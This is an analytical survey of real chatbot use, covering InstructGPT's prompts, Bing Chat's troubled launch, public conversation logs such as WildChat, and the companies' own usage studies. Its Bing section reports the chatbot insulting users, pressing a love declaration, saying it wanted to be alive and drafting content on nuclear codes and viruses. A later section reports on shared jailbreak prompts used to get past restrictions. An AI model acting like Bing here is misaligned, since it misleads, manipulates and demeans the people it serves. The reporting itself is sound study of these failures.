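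However, real users contributed little to this result, since contractors wrote 11,295 of the baseline's 12,725 training prompts and customers wrote only 1,430. People who tried to imagine a wide range of requests, with some waitlist applications to guide them, seem to have come closer to what customers wanted than the public datasets did. This is encouraging for anyone who has to prepare for requests before a product has users. Some of the baseline's lead may also be due to the judges, who came from the same team of contractors that wrote its example answers.

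The public datasets would have compared better in a test on academic tasks. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than the original GPT-3 on several such tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text.

InstructGPT could handle some kinds of requests that were rare in its training data, but not others. It could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. But when a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Its developers suspect that its training data contained too few questions with false premises. They chose these prompts by hand, so the examples don't show how often each outcome occurs.

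### Whose prompts these were

The prompts came from an unusual group of people. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group toward people in the company's networks. About 96% of the prompts were in English. Developers also used the Playground to try things out, so some of the prompts were probably tests of the model rather than work anyone needed done.

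The shares in the table also differ from shares of traffic, because the researchers removed near-duplicates and capped each customer's contribution. A company that classified a million tweets with the same opening instruction might have counted only once. Classification could therefore have been a much larger share of GPT-3's traffic than 3.5%. Players of AI Dungeon would not have counted at all, because they were using a finished application.

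The categories describe what the model had to do with the text and give little information about the subject or why the person was asking. The paper's examples of "chat" include both a customer cancelling a subscription and someone who is "feeling kind of down today". Contractors separately marked 3.9% of the test prompts as requests for advice, but that figure covers advice of every kind. Public logs of chatbot conversations later let outside researchers compare academic tasks with requests from a much wider group of people.

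## Bing Chat's first week, February 2023

On February 7, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft added a chat window to its search engine, Bing, and began letting in people from a waitlist. Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February but moved the event up a couple of weeks to counter Bard, Google's rival chatbot. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

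### A chat window for search

In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches went unanswered, because people used search engines for things they weren't designed to do. Microsoft intended chat for "more complex searches", such as planning a trip or choosing a television. One sample question was whether an Ikea loveseat would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey.

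Bing Chat used an OpenAI model whose training text stopped at a certain date, so the model alone could not report recent events. *Building the New Bing*, by Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, describes how the company addressed this. Software turned the user's question into several search queries, ran them on Bing and passed the results to the model, which wrote an answer with links to its sources. Microsoft called this "grounding", and it was meant to make answers more accurate and up to date.

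Ribas also describes an argument within the team. Some wanted to keep the usual results page and add the model's answers to it, and they pointed to queries from people looking for a particular website. Others wanted to make search a conversation, and their examples were shopping and travel. Neither side seems to have used the example of someone who just wanted to talk.

Microsoft said it was working on three harms: misinformation, discriminatory content and data safety. All of these can turn up in a single answer.

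### What Microsoft reported on February 15

When Microsoft posted about the new Bing's first week, people in over 169 countries were testing it, and 71% had given its answers a thumbs up. Microsoft did not say how many people had rated answers. The complaints about search were mostly ones its designers could have predicted. For instance, Bing struggled with live sports scores, and Microsoft planned to give the model four times as much search data for questions about figures, such as those in financial reports. Some testers wanted Bing to book flights or send email, which it could not do.

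Microsoft was surprised that people used Bing Chat for "social entertainment". A few conversations lasted two hours. OpenAI would be similarly surprised in 2025 by how many people took personal problems to ChatGPT. GeekWire noticed that Microsoft had also changed its description of the product. At the launch, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, had called it "the next generation of search and browsing", but Microsoft's post said it was not a replacement for a search engine.

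Microsoft wrote that it had not "fully" envisioned the social use, so it may have expected some of it. When a reporter asked Bing about its rules that week, it replied that they helped it to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging". Chatbots often describe their own instructions wrongly, but if this description was right, Microsoft had asked for some of the playfulness that, like Siri's jokes, encouraged people to keep chatting.

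### Why long conversations caused trouble

Microsoft said that Bing could become repetitive or drift from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes took on the user's tone.

Both problems follow from how a chat model works. A search engine can handle each query more or less on its own, but a chat model receives the conversation so far along with each new question. At the first question, most of what it receives is Microsoft's instructions and some search results. By the twentieth, it also receives the nineteen earlier questions and its replies to them, any of which can influence its next reply. An angry exchange makes another angry reply more likely. So testing the model on single questions, however many, cannot show how it behaves at question twenty.

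Long conversations explain only some of Bing's failures. One user asked an ordinary search question, when the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool, and Bing's first answer wrongly said that the film had not come out yet. Bing then said that "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022," Fortune (2023) reported. When the user disagreed, Bing called them "unreasonable and stubborn", according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023). Microsoft had built Bing to get current facts right, but it may not have tested enough how Bing responded when it got one wrong and the user argued.

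### Kevin Roose's conversation

On the evening of February 14, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, spent two hours talking to Bing. He published the transcript with *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). The transcript contains 61 messages from Roose.

Roose acknowledged that much of this was probing. By the fifth message, Roose had asked for Bing's code name and its rules. In the fifteenth, Roose introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide. Bing's reply summarized Jung from the web and expressed doubt that it had one. Roose then asked it to try to imagine one and to be "as unfiltered as possible", and the sixteenth reply included the words "I want to be alive."

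A safety filter deleted three replies after Bing had started to show them. The deleted text included an explanation of how to get nuclear access codes and fantasies about making a deadly virus. Microsoft had evidently prepared for this kind of dangerous content. The filter did not stop the declaration of love that followed, probably because such a message doesn't look dangerous.

Roose had been asking Bing to carry on "as a friend". The 42nd message was "i trust you and i like you!", and Bing replied that it trusted and liked him too. Two messages later it said that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and that it was in love with him. Bing's replies had been getting warmer for some time, which is roughly consistent with Microsoft's point about tone, though Roose felt that the declaration came out of nowhere.

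For much of the next hour, Bing kept returning to love, even though Roose objected, said he was happily married, and tried to talk about films and programming languages. It still followed his questions, listing Python, C++ and Java when he asked about languages. Fifteen replies in a row, from the 44th to the 58th, ended with "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" By this stage the model seems to have been copying its own earlier replies more than Roose's tone.

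In the 59th message, the user asked for help buying a rake. Bing gave sensible advice about materials and handles, which would have passed a test that asked only about the rake, but two messages later it was talking about love again.

### What the caps cost

On February 17, in a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

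Even at 1%, there would be 10,000 long conversations in every million. They would also make up a larger share of turns than of conversations. If 50 messages means 25 turns, and the other 99% of conversations averaged three turns each, the long ones would account for about 8% of everything people asked.

The five-turn cap prevented a slow drift over dozens of messages but did less about quick provocation or plain mistakes. It would have ended Roose's session just after he asked to see Bing's rules. However, someone could still open a new session by asking about the shadow self, and five turns would be enough for an argument about a film's release date.

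The limit of five questions per chat also interrupted people who were using chat as Microsoft had advertised it. Someone planning a trip would have to explain the dates, budget and destination again to ask a sixth question. Ordinary Bing searches also counted toward the daily limit, so a person could use up their chats without chatting much.

Users asked for longer conversations, and Microsoft began relaxing the limits within days. It announced the first increase in *The new Bing and Edge*. Neowin reported later increases in *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* and *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*. Digital Trends (2023) also reported later increases, as did Windows Central in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and a later item.

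| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | A sixth question meant starting over, and searches used up the daily limit |
| About February 21 | 6 | 60 | One more question, but searches still counted |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Searches no longer counted, but sessions were as short as before |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | A ninth question meant starting over |
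| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Longer planning and research still had to restart |
| Later | 15 | 150 | Mostly a problem for long projects and long chats |
| Later still | 20 | 200 | The same, for fewer people |

The last cap allowed sessions longer than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. Microsoft presumably believed by then that it had improved the model, and Mehdi credited "steady progress" by its engineers in his March 8 notice. Microsoft had also started testing a setting that let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers, so people who wanted a chattier Bing could choose one.

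Microsoft restricted the subjects of conversations as well as their length. According to the Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023), by February 22 Bing was declining questions about how it worked and what rules it followed, which it had answered a week earlier. It also ended the conversation if someone asked about its feelings or about Sydney. These restrictions blocked people trying to provoke Bing, but also anyone with a practical reason to ask, such as wanting to know how far to trust its answers.

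### Whether Microsoft could have known

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." Mehdi told NPR much the same in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). He said Microsoft had not expected hours-long conversations that turned personal, and that the bad cases were "literally a handful" among a million testers.

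Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already made this argument on launch day, before the complaints. He said of fitting AI to human preferences that "you're not going to do that in a lab" (Fortune, 2023). The preview was also limited, and Microsoft acted quickly once the complaints became public.

But people outside Microsoft had already seen similar behavior. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Bing chatbot called "Sidney". Mollman (2023) reports that the chatbot turned rude after the user compared it to a robot named Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

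Fortune could not confirm that the quoted replies were real, but they closely resemble those from February. Digital Trends found, in *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago*, that nobody had edited the posts since their original dates. Other users in the thread described similar experiences, including one from December 5 that Marcus (2023) points to in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*

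Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India since late 2020, but said the chatbot used "earlier models", so the trial is weaker evidence about the February product than it first appears. But Warren's sources said that Sydney had much less personality until late 2022, after OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft. The November complaint may therefore have been about a chatbot quite close to the one Microsoft launched.

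The post doesn't seem to have reached the people who needed it. The support agent who answered asked whether it was about Bing, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

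Scott's claim is too strong. Roose needed 16 messages to get Bing to write that it wanted to be alive, and an employee could have typed them. Microsoft more modestly said that long, intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", but that describes the tests Microsoft chose to run. Microsoft also had a reason to try provoking the model, since Twitter users had got its chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

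Microsoft could not easily have learned in a lab how many people would want to talk to a search engine for two hours. It needed real users for that, and it already had some in India. The forum thread supports Microsoft's view that real users find things testers miss, but it also suggests that Microsoft could have learned about the chatbot's rudeness about ten weeks before the launch if someone on the Bing team had been reading the complaints.

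## WildChat and other public logs of chatbot conversations

Microsoft could read what a million people typed to Bing, while outsiders had only Kevin Roose's transcript, a forum thread and whatever other users posted. AI companies seldom release such logs, partly because competitors could learn from them. Starting in April 2023, researchers built their own, mostly by offering free access to chatbots. Much of what outsiders know about requests to assistants comes from these logs, but each one records an unusual group of people.

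### Three ways to collect conversations

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. One passed messages to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other to GPT-4. Visitors paid nothing and needed no account, but had to agree to data collection and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish what they typed.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) draws on conversations from a free website that offered 25 models. The default was Vicuna, an open model that some of the same researchers had helped build. Visitors could talk to one model or use Chatbot Arena, where two models answered the same question side by side and the visitor could vote for the better answer. Visitors consented to the publication of their conversations by accepting the terms of use.

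In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected publicly shared conversations rather than running a chatbot themselves. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude all let users create a public link to a conversation. The researchers searched the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, for these links and downloaded the conversations. Of these, 72% were with ChatGPT and only 946 were with Claude.

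| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 | 142,808 |
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Internet addresses, a rough count of users | 204,736 | 210,479 | Unknown |
| Share in English | 53% | 78% | 62% |
| Next most common language | Chinese | Portuguese | Japanese |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
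| User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Largest kind of request | Writing | Coding and software | Seeking information |

Public chatbot logs differ in which kinds of request are most common. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, 62% of the opening English prompts asked for help with writing, 14% for analysis or an explanation of a decision, 7% for code, and about 6% each for facts and mathematics. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters and found that most concerned coding and software. In ShareChat, 40% of requests sought information and 12% sought technical help, averaged across the five products. The share seeking information was 63% for Perplexity, which is built around web search, and 34% for ChatGPT.

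Some of this disagreement comes from the labels. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sorted a later release of WildChat into 30 subject areas. Among its less active users, creative writing made up 22% of conversations and programming 15%. The two analyses cover different periods and people, but a category called "assisting or creative writing" will also include cover letters and school essays that a category for creative writing alone leaves out.

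Zhao and colleagues checked WildChat for toxic messages with two detection programs, OpenAI's moderation tool and the open-source Detoxify. At least one program flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. The researchers checked messages that only one program had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Sexual content accounted for 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted whole conversations rather than individual messages, and found that 5.4% contained at least one flagged message.

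### How each route shaped the sample

Zhao and colleagues expected their users to come mainly from the IT world, because of where they hosted the chatbots, and from the Reddit communities where people had posted the link. They also thought anonymity might have attracted people with requests they would not make from a registered account. Location probably also affected who used the chatbots, since about 30% of WildChat's IP addresses were in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. For many of these users, the free chatbot may have been the easiest way to reach an OpenAI model.

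According to Zheng and colleagues, most visitors to the LMSYS site were "LLM hobbyists and researchers" who wanted to try the latest models. A visitor comparing two models has a reason to ask a riddle whose answer they already know. People who need a letter to a landlord are more likely to use whichever assistant they already have than to visit the site.

Requests on that site also varied by model. OpenAI's tool flagged a user message in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B but in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. People might have been adjusting their requests to what a model will do, as Vafa and colleagues describe, although both models usually went along with such requests, giving a flagged reply in 85% of these conversations for Vicuna-13B and 95% for Vicuna-33B. A small number of very active users seems at least as likely an explanation.

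ShareChat's users did not know that researchers would read their conversations, so they had one less reason to behave unnaturally. But they chose which conversations to make public, and people presumably share clever answers more readily than conversations about marital arguments. Yan and colleagues think this selection explains the low toxicity rate. The conversations also cover different periods for different products. Those with Grok begin only in December 2024, so a difference between Grok and ChatGPT may partly be a difference between 2025 and 2023.

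Programs as well as people sent messages to the free chatbots. In two of the 20 clusters from the LMSYS site, Zheng and colleagues found many near-identical prompts that someone had probably submitted with a script. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing these logs, describes a cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Many of these conversations start with the same long instruction. They would probably count as creative writing, so one popular template may account for part of that category's 62% share of WildChat.

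Automated use of the chatbot seems to have grown as WildChat expanded. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) puts the later release, WildChat-4.8M, at about 4.8 million conversations. In the 3.2 million that Yan and colleagues examined, the average user message was nearly seven times as long as in the first release, and the average conversation had shrunk from 2.5 turns to 1.6. Both changes would be expected if programs were submitting documents and stopping once they got an answer. Hicke and Tomlinson found large batches of identical templates for tasks such as translation, and they excluded everything from September 2024 onward to avoid the period with the worst of this repetition.

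### What academic datasets left out

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers found that public datasets poorly matched what GPT-3's customers asked. A separate group's paper, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), repeated the comparison with conversations from ShareGPT, a browser extension for publishing one's chats with ChatGPT. It used 94,145 samples, made by splitting about 51,000 conversations that were often too long to process whole.

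GPT-4 read each sample, identified its subject, summarized the request in a sentence and then named the task in its own words, which produced 13,783 different names. The researchers merged those that meant the same thing, such as "recipe suggestions" and "cooking tips". Three graduate students checked 100 of GPT-4's labels and judged none incorrect, though some were only partly right.

To represent academic work, the researchers grouped 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face by task. Question answering and text classification made up more than two thirds. In ShareGPT, almost every request was for freely written text, with about 21% asking for help with writing and 20% for help with code. The subject matter also differed, with more than 80% of the datasets drawing on Wikipedia or news.

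They then looked closely at six kinds of request that together made up about 23% of the samples.

| Kind of request | Share | What one user wanted | What earlier research mostly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | An account of metaphor in a Robert Frost poem | Sorting texts into fixed categories |
| Evaluation | 4% | A score out of 100 for a résumé | Scoring summaries and translations |
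| Discussion | 3.8% | A view on local or overseas charities | Structured debate on set subjects |
| Advice | 3% | Whether to worry about a father's threats | Rule-based consultation in medicine, law and finance |
| Planning | 2.7% | A route from London to Nice in an electric car | Simple actions such as arranging blocks |
| Design | 2.5% | Logo ideas for a startup | Database structures and user interfaces |

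Researchers have worked on planning since at least 1969, and programs were giving medical advice in the 1970s, but users' requests on these subjects mostly took a new form. For example, the driver bound for Nice wanted to drive no more than five hours a day, stop to charge the car, and reach Calais in time for the train home, with everything else undecided. A program's ability to stack blocks in the right order does not show that it can help with such a request.

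Calling the six "overlooked" was partly a judgment. The researchers chose them because they were neither dominant nor very rare, then compared them with earlier work by reading it. Counting datasets also gives an obscure one the same weight as one that every laboratory uses. Coding benchmarks matched users' requests fairly well, since users often asked for the code generation and debugging that those benchmarks already covered. Still, the main finding agrees with OpenAI's. OpenAI's customers and ShareGPT's volunteers were different people using different products, so the mismatch is probably not an accident of either sample.

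### What users say after the first message

These comparisons focus more on what people want than on how a conversation develops. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) hoped to train models on people's reactions to earlier answers, so in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* they had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat into five types.

| Type of message | Share | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% | "write a 2000 word essay" on political ideologies |
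| New request | 40.4% | "write a long poem about AI", after opening with "hi" |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% | "i said 2000 + word" |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% | "give me 20 more", for the second time |
| Praise | 1.3% | "Thank you" |

If 27% of the messages in the table are first requests, the conversations it covers averaged 3.7 user messages. WildChat's overall average is 2.5, so the table probably leaves out the 59% of conversations that ended after a single exchange. A little over a third of the follow-up messages in the table were retries with feedback.

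This does not mean that a third of the answers were bad, because GPT-4o was given only the user's first request and the later message, without the assistant's reply. It also applied the retry label broadly. When one user asked what wearing a hood signified in a fictional world and then how different social classes there would see it, GPT-4o labeled the second question a retry, though it reads more like a follow-up from someone who was enjoying the answers. The low share of praise is equally weak evidence of dissatisfaction because, as Jin and colleagues point out, satisfied users often leave without commenting.

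The proportions change greatly later in a conversation, and after the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback. People who switch subjects have probably left by then, and those who remain are often working on one piece of text. Their messages average 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request. A message like "make them creative" cannot be used in a test by itself, because it makes no sense without the list of summer camp themes before it.

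### How users probe

Some people begin with a greeting, perhaps to find out what they are talking to. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes "How is it going today?" and also "What is my ip address?", which reads like a test of what information the model can access. GPT-3.5 replied to the second that it had no access to personal information and suggested a search engine. GPT-4 replied only, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Its user could not tell whether the model lacked the information or was refusing to give it, a difficulty users of PLANES also had four decades earlier.

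Some users give the model a role. One WildChat user, who had homework to do and thought a role would help, wrote "you are professional math teacher" and then asked for the equation of a circle. Others use role-play to test whether a model will say something in character that it would otherwise refuse to say.

After a refusal, some users reword the request, give it a more respectable purpose or present it as fiction. Many use prompts written by other people. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven prompts that were shared online for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions and found them 9,845 times. The most common appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 internet addresses, an average of about 18 times each. People who reused a prompt this often presumably knew what it did and wanted the output, most often sexual stories, judging by the prompts' names. Counting every such attempt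 as probing would therefore overstate how many people were exploring the model's limits.

The seven prompts appeared in fewer than 1% of WildChat's conversations, even if each appearance was in a separate one. This is a minimum for probing, since it leaves out rarer prompts and anything users wrote themselves. There seems to be no good count of probing as a whole, and the usual ways of cleaning a log make one harder to get. For example, Zheng and colleagues removed prompts shorter than 32 characters before clustering topics, which would exclude the greeting and the question about the IP address, both 22 characters long.

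*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI". However, before sampling 100,000 conversations, the study removed immediate refusals and conversations that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of failures that users do not notice, but they also remove many of the people who were testing what the model would do.

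### How people's ways of asking form and persist

Luger and Sellen's interviews suggested that voice assistant users quickly settled on phrases that worked. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for a similar pattern in WildChat. They followed 7,955 users, identified by internet address, across 139,535 conversations and studied only the first message of each.

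The researchers used a version of the log that separates what a person wants from how the person asks for it. In "Please write a Python program", the program is the task and "please" is part of how the person asks. A language model then turned each part into a list of numbers so the researchers could measure how much it differed from the same user's earlier messages. They counted it as a new type if it differed from all of them by more than a set threshold.

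Among the 2,032 long-term users, the number of task types rose steadily with the number of conversations, while the number of ways of asking soon leveled off:

task types ≈ 0.645 × conversations + 0.898

ways of asking ≈ 1.004 × log(conversations + 0.768) + 0.450

After five conversations, the formulas give about four types of task and two ways of asking. After 20, they give about 14 types of task but only three or four ways of asking. The exact numbers depend on the threshold, but the researchers found the same pattern with several other thresholds.

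One user's requests became blunter over seven conversations. The first request began with "Please" and asked for a Python program. By the fourth, the user was typing bare instructions, and soon added "simple words only" to requests about customer service, a story and an article on markets.

Users kept their personal styles as they gained experience rather than becoming more alike, and much of each style was visible early. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in about 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The ratio between the two groups' rates ranged from about 6 to 49 for the other 12 words and phrases the researchers tested, but was only a little over two for a comma and the letter "b", which they included for comparison.

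Zhu and colleagues call the effect of early wording "priming", but the simplest alternative explanation is that some people are consistently polite. They tried to account for this with a statistical model that gave each user a separate baseline.

This adjustment probably cannot settle the question, because early use of "please" is itself a sign of a polite person, and the model cannot show how the same person would have behaved after a different start. Zhu and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish causes. An experiment could, for example by showing some new users different sample prompts from others and following them all for a month.

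Users mostly kept to their habits, but when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began trying new ways of asking again. A new model may therefore change how people make requests as well as what they ask about, at least for a while.

### How WildChat users compare with Copilot users

Researchers have built benchmarks from WildChat and used it as a stand-in for companies' private traffic, so it matters how typical its users are. Hicke and Tomlinson could compare them with users of a commercial product because Tomlinson works at Microsoft. For the comparison, they used about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, who seemed to have started using it between April and September 2024.

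| Share of conversations among users active on 10 days or fewer | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 2.4% |

WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, those active on 26 days or more, but a clear gap remained. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical users. Copilot's data is also skewed because it belongs to a search engine. Simple lookups made up 62% of its requests at the start of the period and 49% at the end, and people who wanted a short story may have gone elsewhere. Two chatbots in the same year can differ sixfold in their share of creative writing, which is reason enough not to apply a percentage from one product to another.

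Over the six months, Copilot's users as a group wrote longer sentences and asked for more complex work, mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users from the start. Individuals changed much less, so a company looking only at the overall trend in its log could mistake the arrival of new users for learning by existing ones. Likewise, people who went on to use Copilot heavily were already asking for different things in their first conversations. Individual users did narrow their range, covering roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject by the end, much as Siri's users had. In WildChat, all but the most active users broadened theirs, but that result is less certain because an internet address is a poor way to follow one person.

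Public logs are much better evidence that a kind of request exists than of how common it is. One WildChat user asked "is it wrong to feel depressed?" and, in the next message, requested code for a web page that would split a bill. A survey of chatbot use would probably miss that sequence, but a designer can write a test for it without knowing how common it is. If a log contains few conversations about illness or divorce, that is weaker evidence that such requests are rare, because users may have avoided those subjects after agreeing to let strangers publish what they typed.

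## What ChatGPT and Claude are used for: the companies' own usage studies

WildChat's users had agreed to let other people read their messages. By July 2025, about 700 million people a week used ChatGPT without such an agreement, and only OpenAI could measure what they asked for. That September, it published *How People Use ChatGPT*, in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted about 1.1 million messages by subject and purpose without reading any of them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes similar studies in a series called the Economic Index.

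### How OpenAI sorted messages that nobody read

The researchers, who included economists from Harvard and Duke, randomly selected conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 on OpenAI's plans for individuals (Free, Plus and Pro) and took one message from each. They excluded business and education accounts, closed or banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who had not logged in, gave an age under 18, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

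The study probably understates sensitive requests, because people may delete those conversations or opt out of training before starting them. It probably also understates misuse, which can get an account banned, and work use, since many companies pay for business accounts. Each conversation supplied one message, so a two-hour conversation counted the same as a single question.

Software removed personal details from each message, and then GPT-5-mini, a small language model, assigned the labels. The model's input also included up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" is unclear on its own.

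One classifier labeled each message by whether it was likely to be part of someone's job. It counted "Rewrite this HR complaint" as work, but not "does ice reduce pimples?" Another assigned each message to one of 24 kinds of request, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. They adapted the list of 24 from one that OpenAI's research teams already used, so it reflects what the company had thought to look for. A kind of request missing from the list would end up under "other" or in the nearest category. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that groups similar conversations into topics instead of starting from a list.

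Nobody could check the labels against ChatGPT messages, so the researchers tested the classifiers on WildChat conversations that people had also labeled. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post, objects that the test used only 149 conversations and that the people labeling them often disagreed. A kind of request that made up 2% of those conversations would appear about three times, too few to tell how reliably a classifier finds it.

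Labeling errors also distort rare kinds of request the most:

measured share = (true share × hit rate) + ((1 − true share) × false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the proportion of such requests that the classifier finds, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of other messages it wrongly includes. Suppose these are 90% and 1%. A topic that makes up 30% of messages would be measured at 27.7%, but one that makes up 2% would be measured at 2.8%, nearly 40% too high. Sampling more messages would not fix this, because with a million of them, chance already accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point. Changes in a topic's share over time are more reliable than the share itself, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same.

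A classifier that works on WildChat may also do worse elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations by writing questions for Claude to answer about each one. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, but according to Anthropic, some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat conversations tend to be casual and creative. OpenAI's classifiers may have the same weakness.

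### What people asked ChatGPT for

Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together made up nearly 80% of messages.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | A workout plan for one person's goals and fitness |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | Making an email more formal |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon |
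| Technical help | 12% | 5% | Writing or fixing code |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | Creating an image |

Chatterji and colleagues classify a request as guidance if the answer depends on who is asking, and as information if it doesn't. A program can check marathon times against an answer key, but it can't check a workout plan that way. Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for 10.2% of messages, compared with 4.2% for programming and 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection.

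In about two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarize or otherwise work on text they had supplied. Among the prompts OpenAI had collected for InstructGPT, requests for new text outnumbered requests for rewriting and summarizing by about four to one. Those prompts came from developers trying out a model, and the categories don't match exactly. Still, a company that kept testing on the older mix would pay too little attention to whether its model can fix a paragraph without changing the writer's meaning.

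The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. Over the whole period, 49% were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing" (requesting a draft, code or other output), and 11% were "expressing" a view or feeling without requesting anything. Asking and doing had equal shares in July 2024. By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6%, doing had fallen to 34.6%, and expressing had risen to 13.8%. About one message in seven therefore contained no question or instruction, so a conventional benchmark would have nothing to score. Doing still made up 56% of work messages.

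Another classifier labeled whether users sounded satisfied, based on their next message. By July 2025, satisfied reactions were more than four times as common as dissatisfied ones. Averaged over the study period, the ratio was only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia. Multimedia's share of requests was growing quickly, even though ChatGPT disappointed users unusually often there. OpenAI has not published the classifier's instructions. Its image models have improved since the study.

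### Why the share of work fell

In June 2024, people sent ChatGPT about 238 million messages a day unrelated to work, or 53% of the total. A year later they sent 1.9 billion a day, or 73%. Work messages also more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

Newcomers used ChatGPT more casually, but they account for only a small part of the change. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the paper, writes in his newsletter, forklightning, that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. Some of these people may have moved their work elsewhere. When an employer buys a business account, its staff's work requests drop out of the sample while their personal ones remain.

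Programming shows how this can mislead. Deming called its 4.2% share "a much smaller share than I expected to see". He studied ChatGPT's traffic but did not design the product, so his surprise is poor evidence of what OpenAI had expected. It does fit earlier economic research, which Chatterji and colleagues say dealt almost exclusively with workplace tasks. But the figure covers only code requests typed into ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that programmers had moved to the API, to code editors with built-in AI, and to agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which carry out programming tasks over many steps. Coding requests may have become rare in the chat window because people had found a better place to make them, whereas Siri's users gave up on some requests altogether.

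### ChatGPT's request mix in September 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI began publishing regular usage figures as OpenAI Signals, which it presents as a common reference point for policymakers, researchers and the public (OpenAI, 2026). Signals uses the paper's classifier instructions, which OpenAI has published. The October 2026 release covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Over that period, work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of messages (Rijo, 2026).

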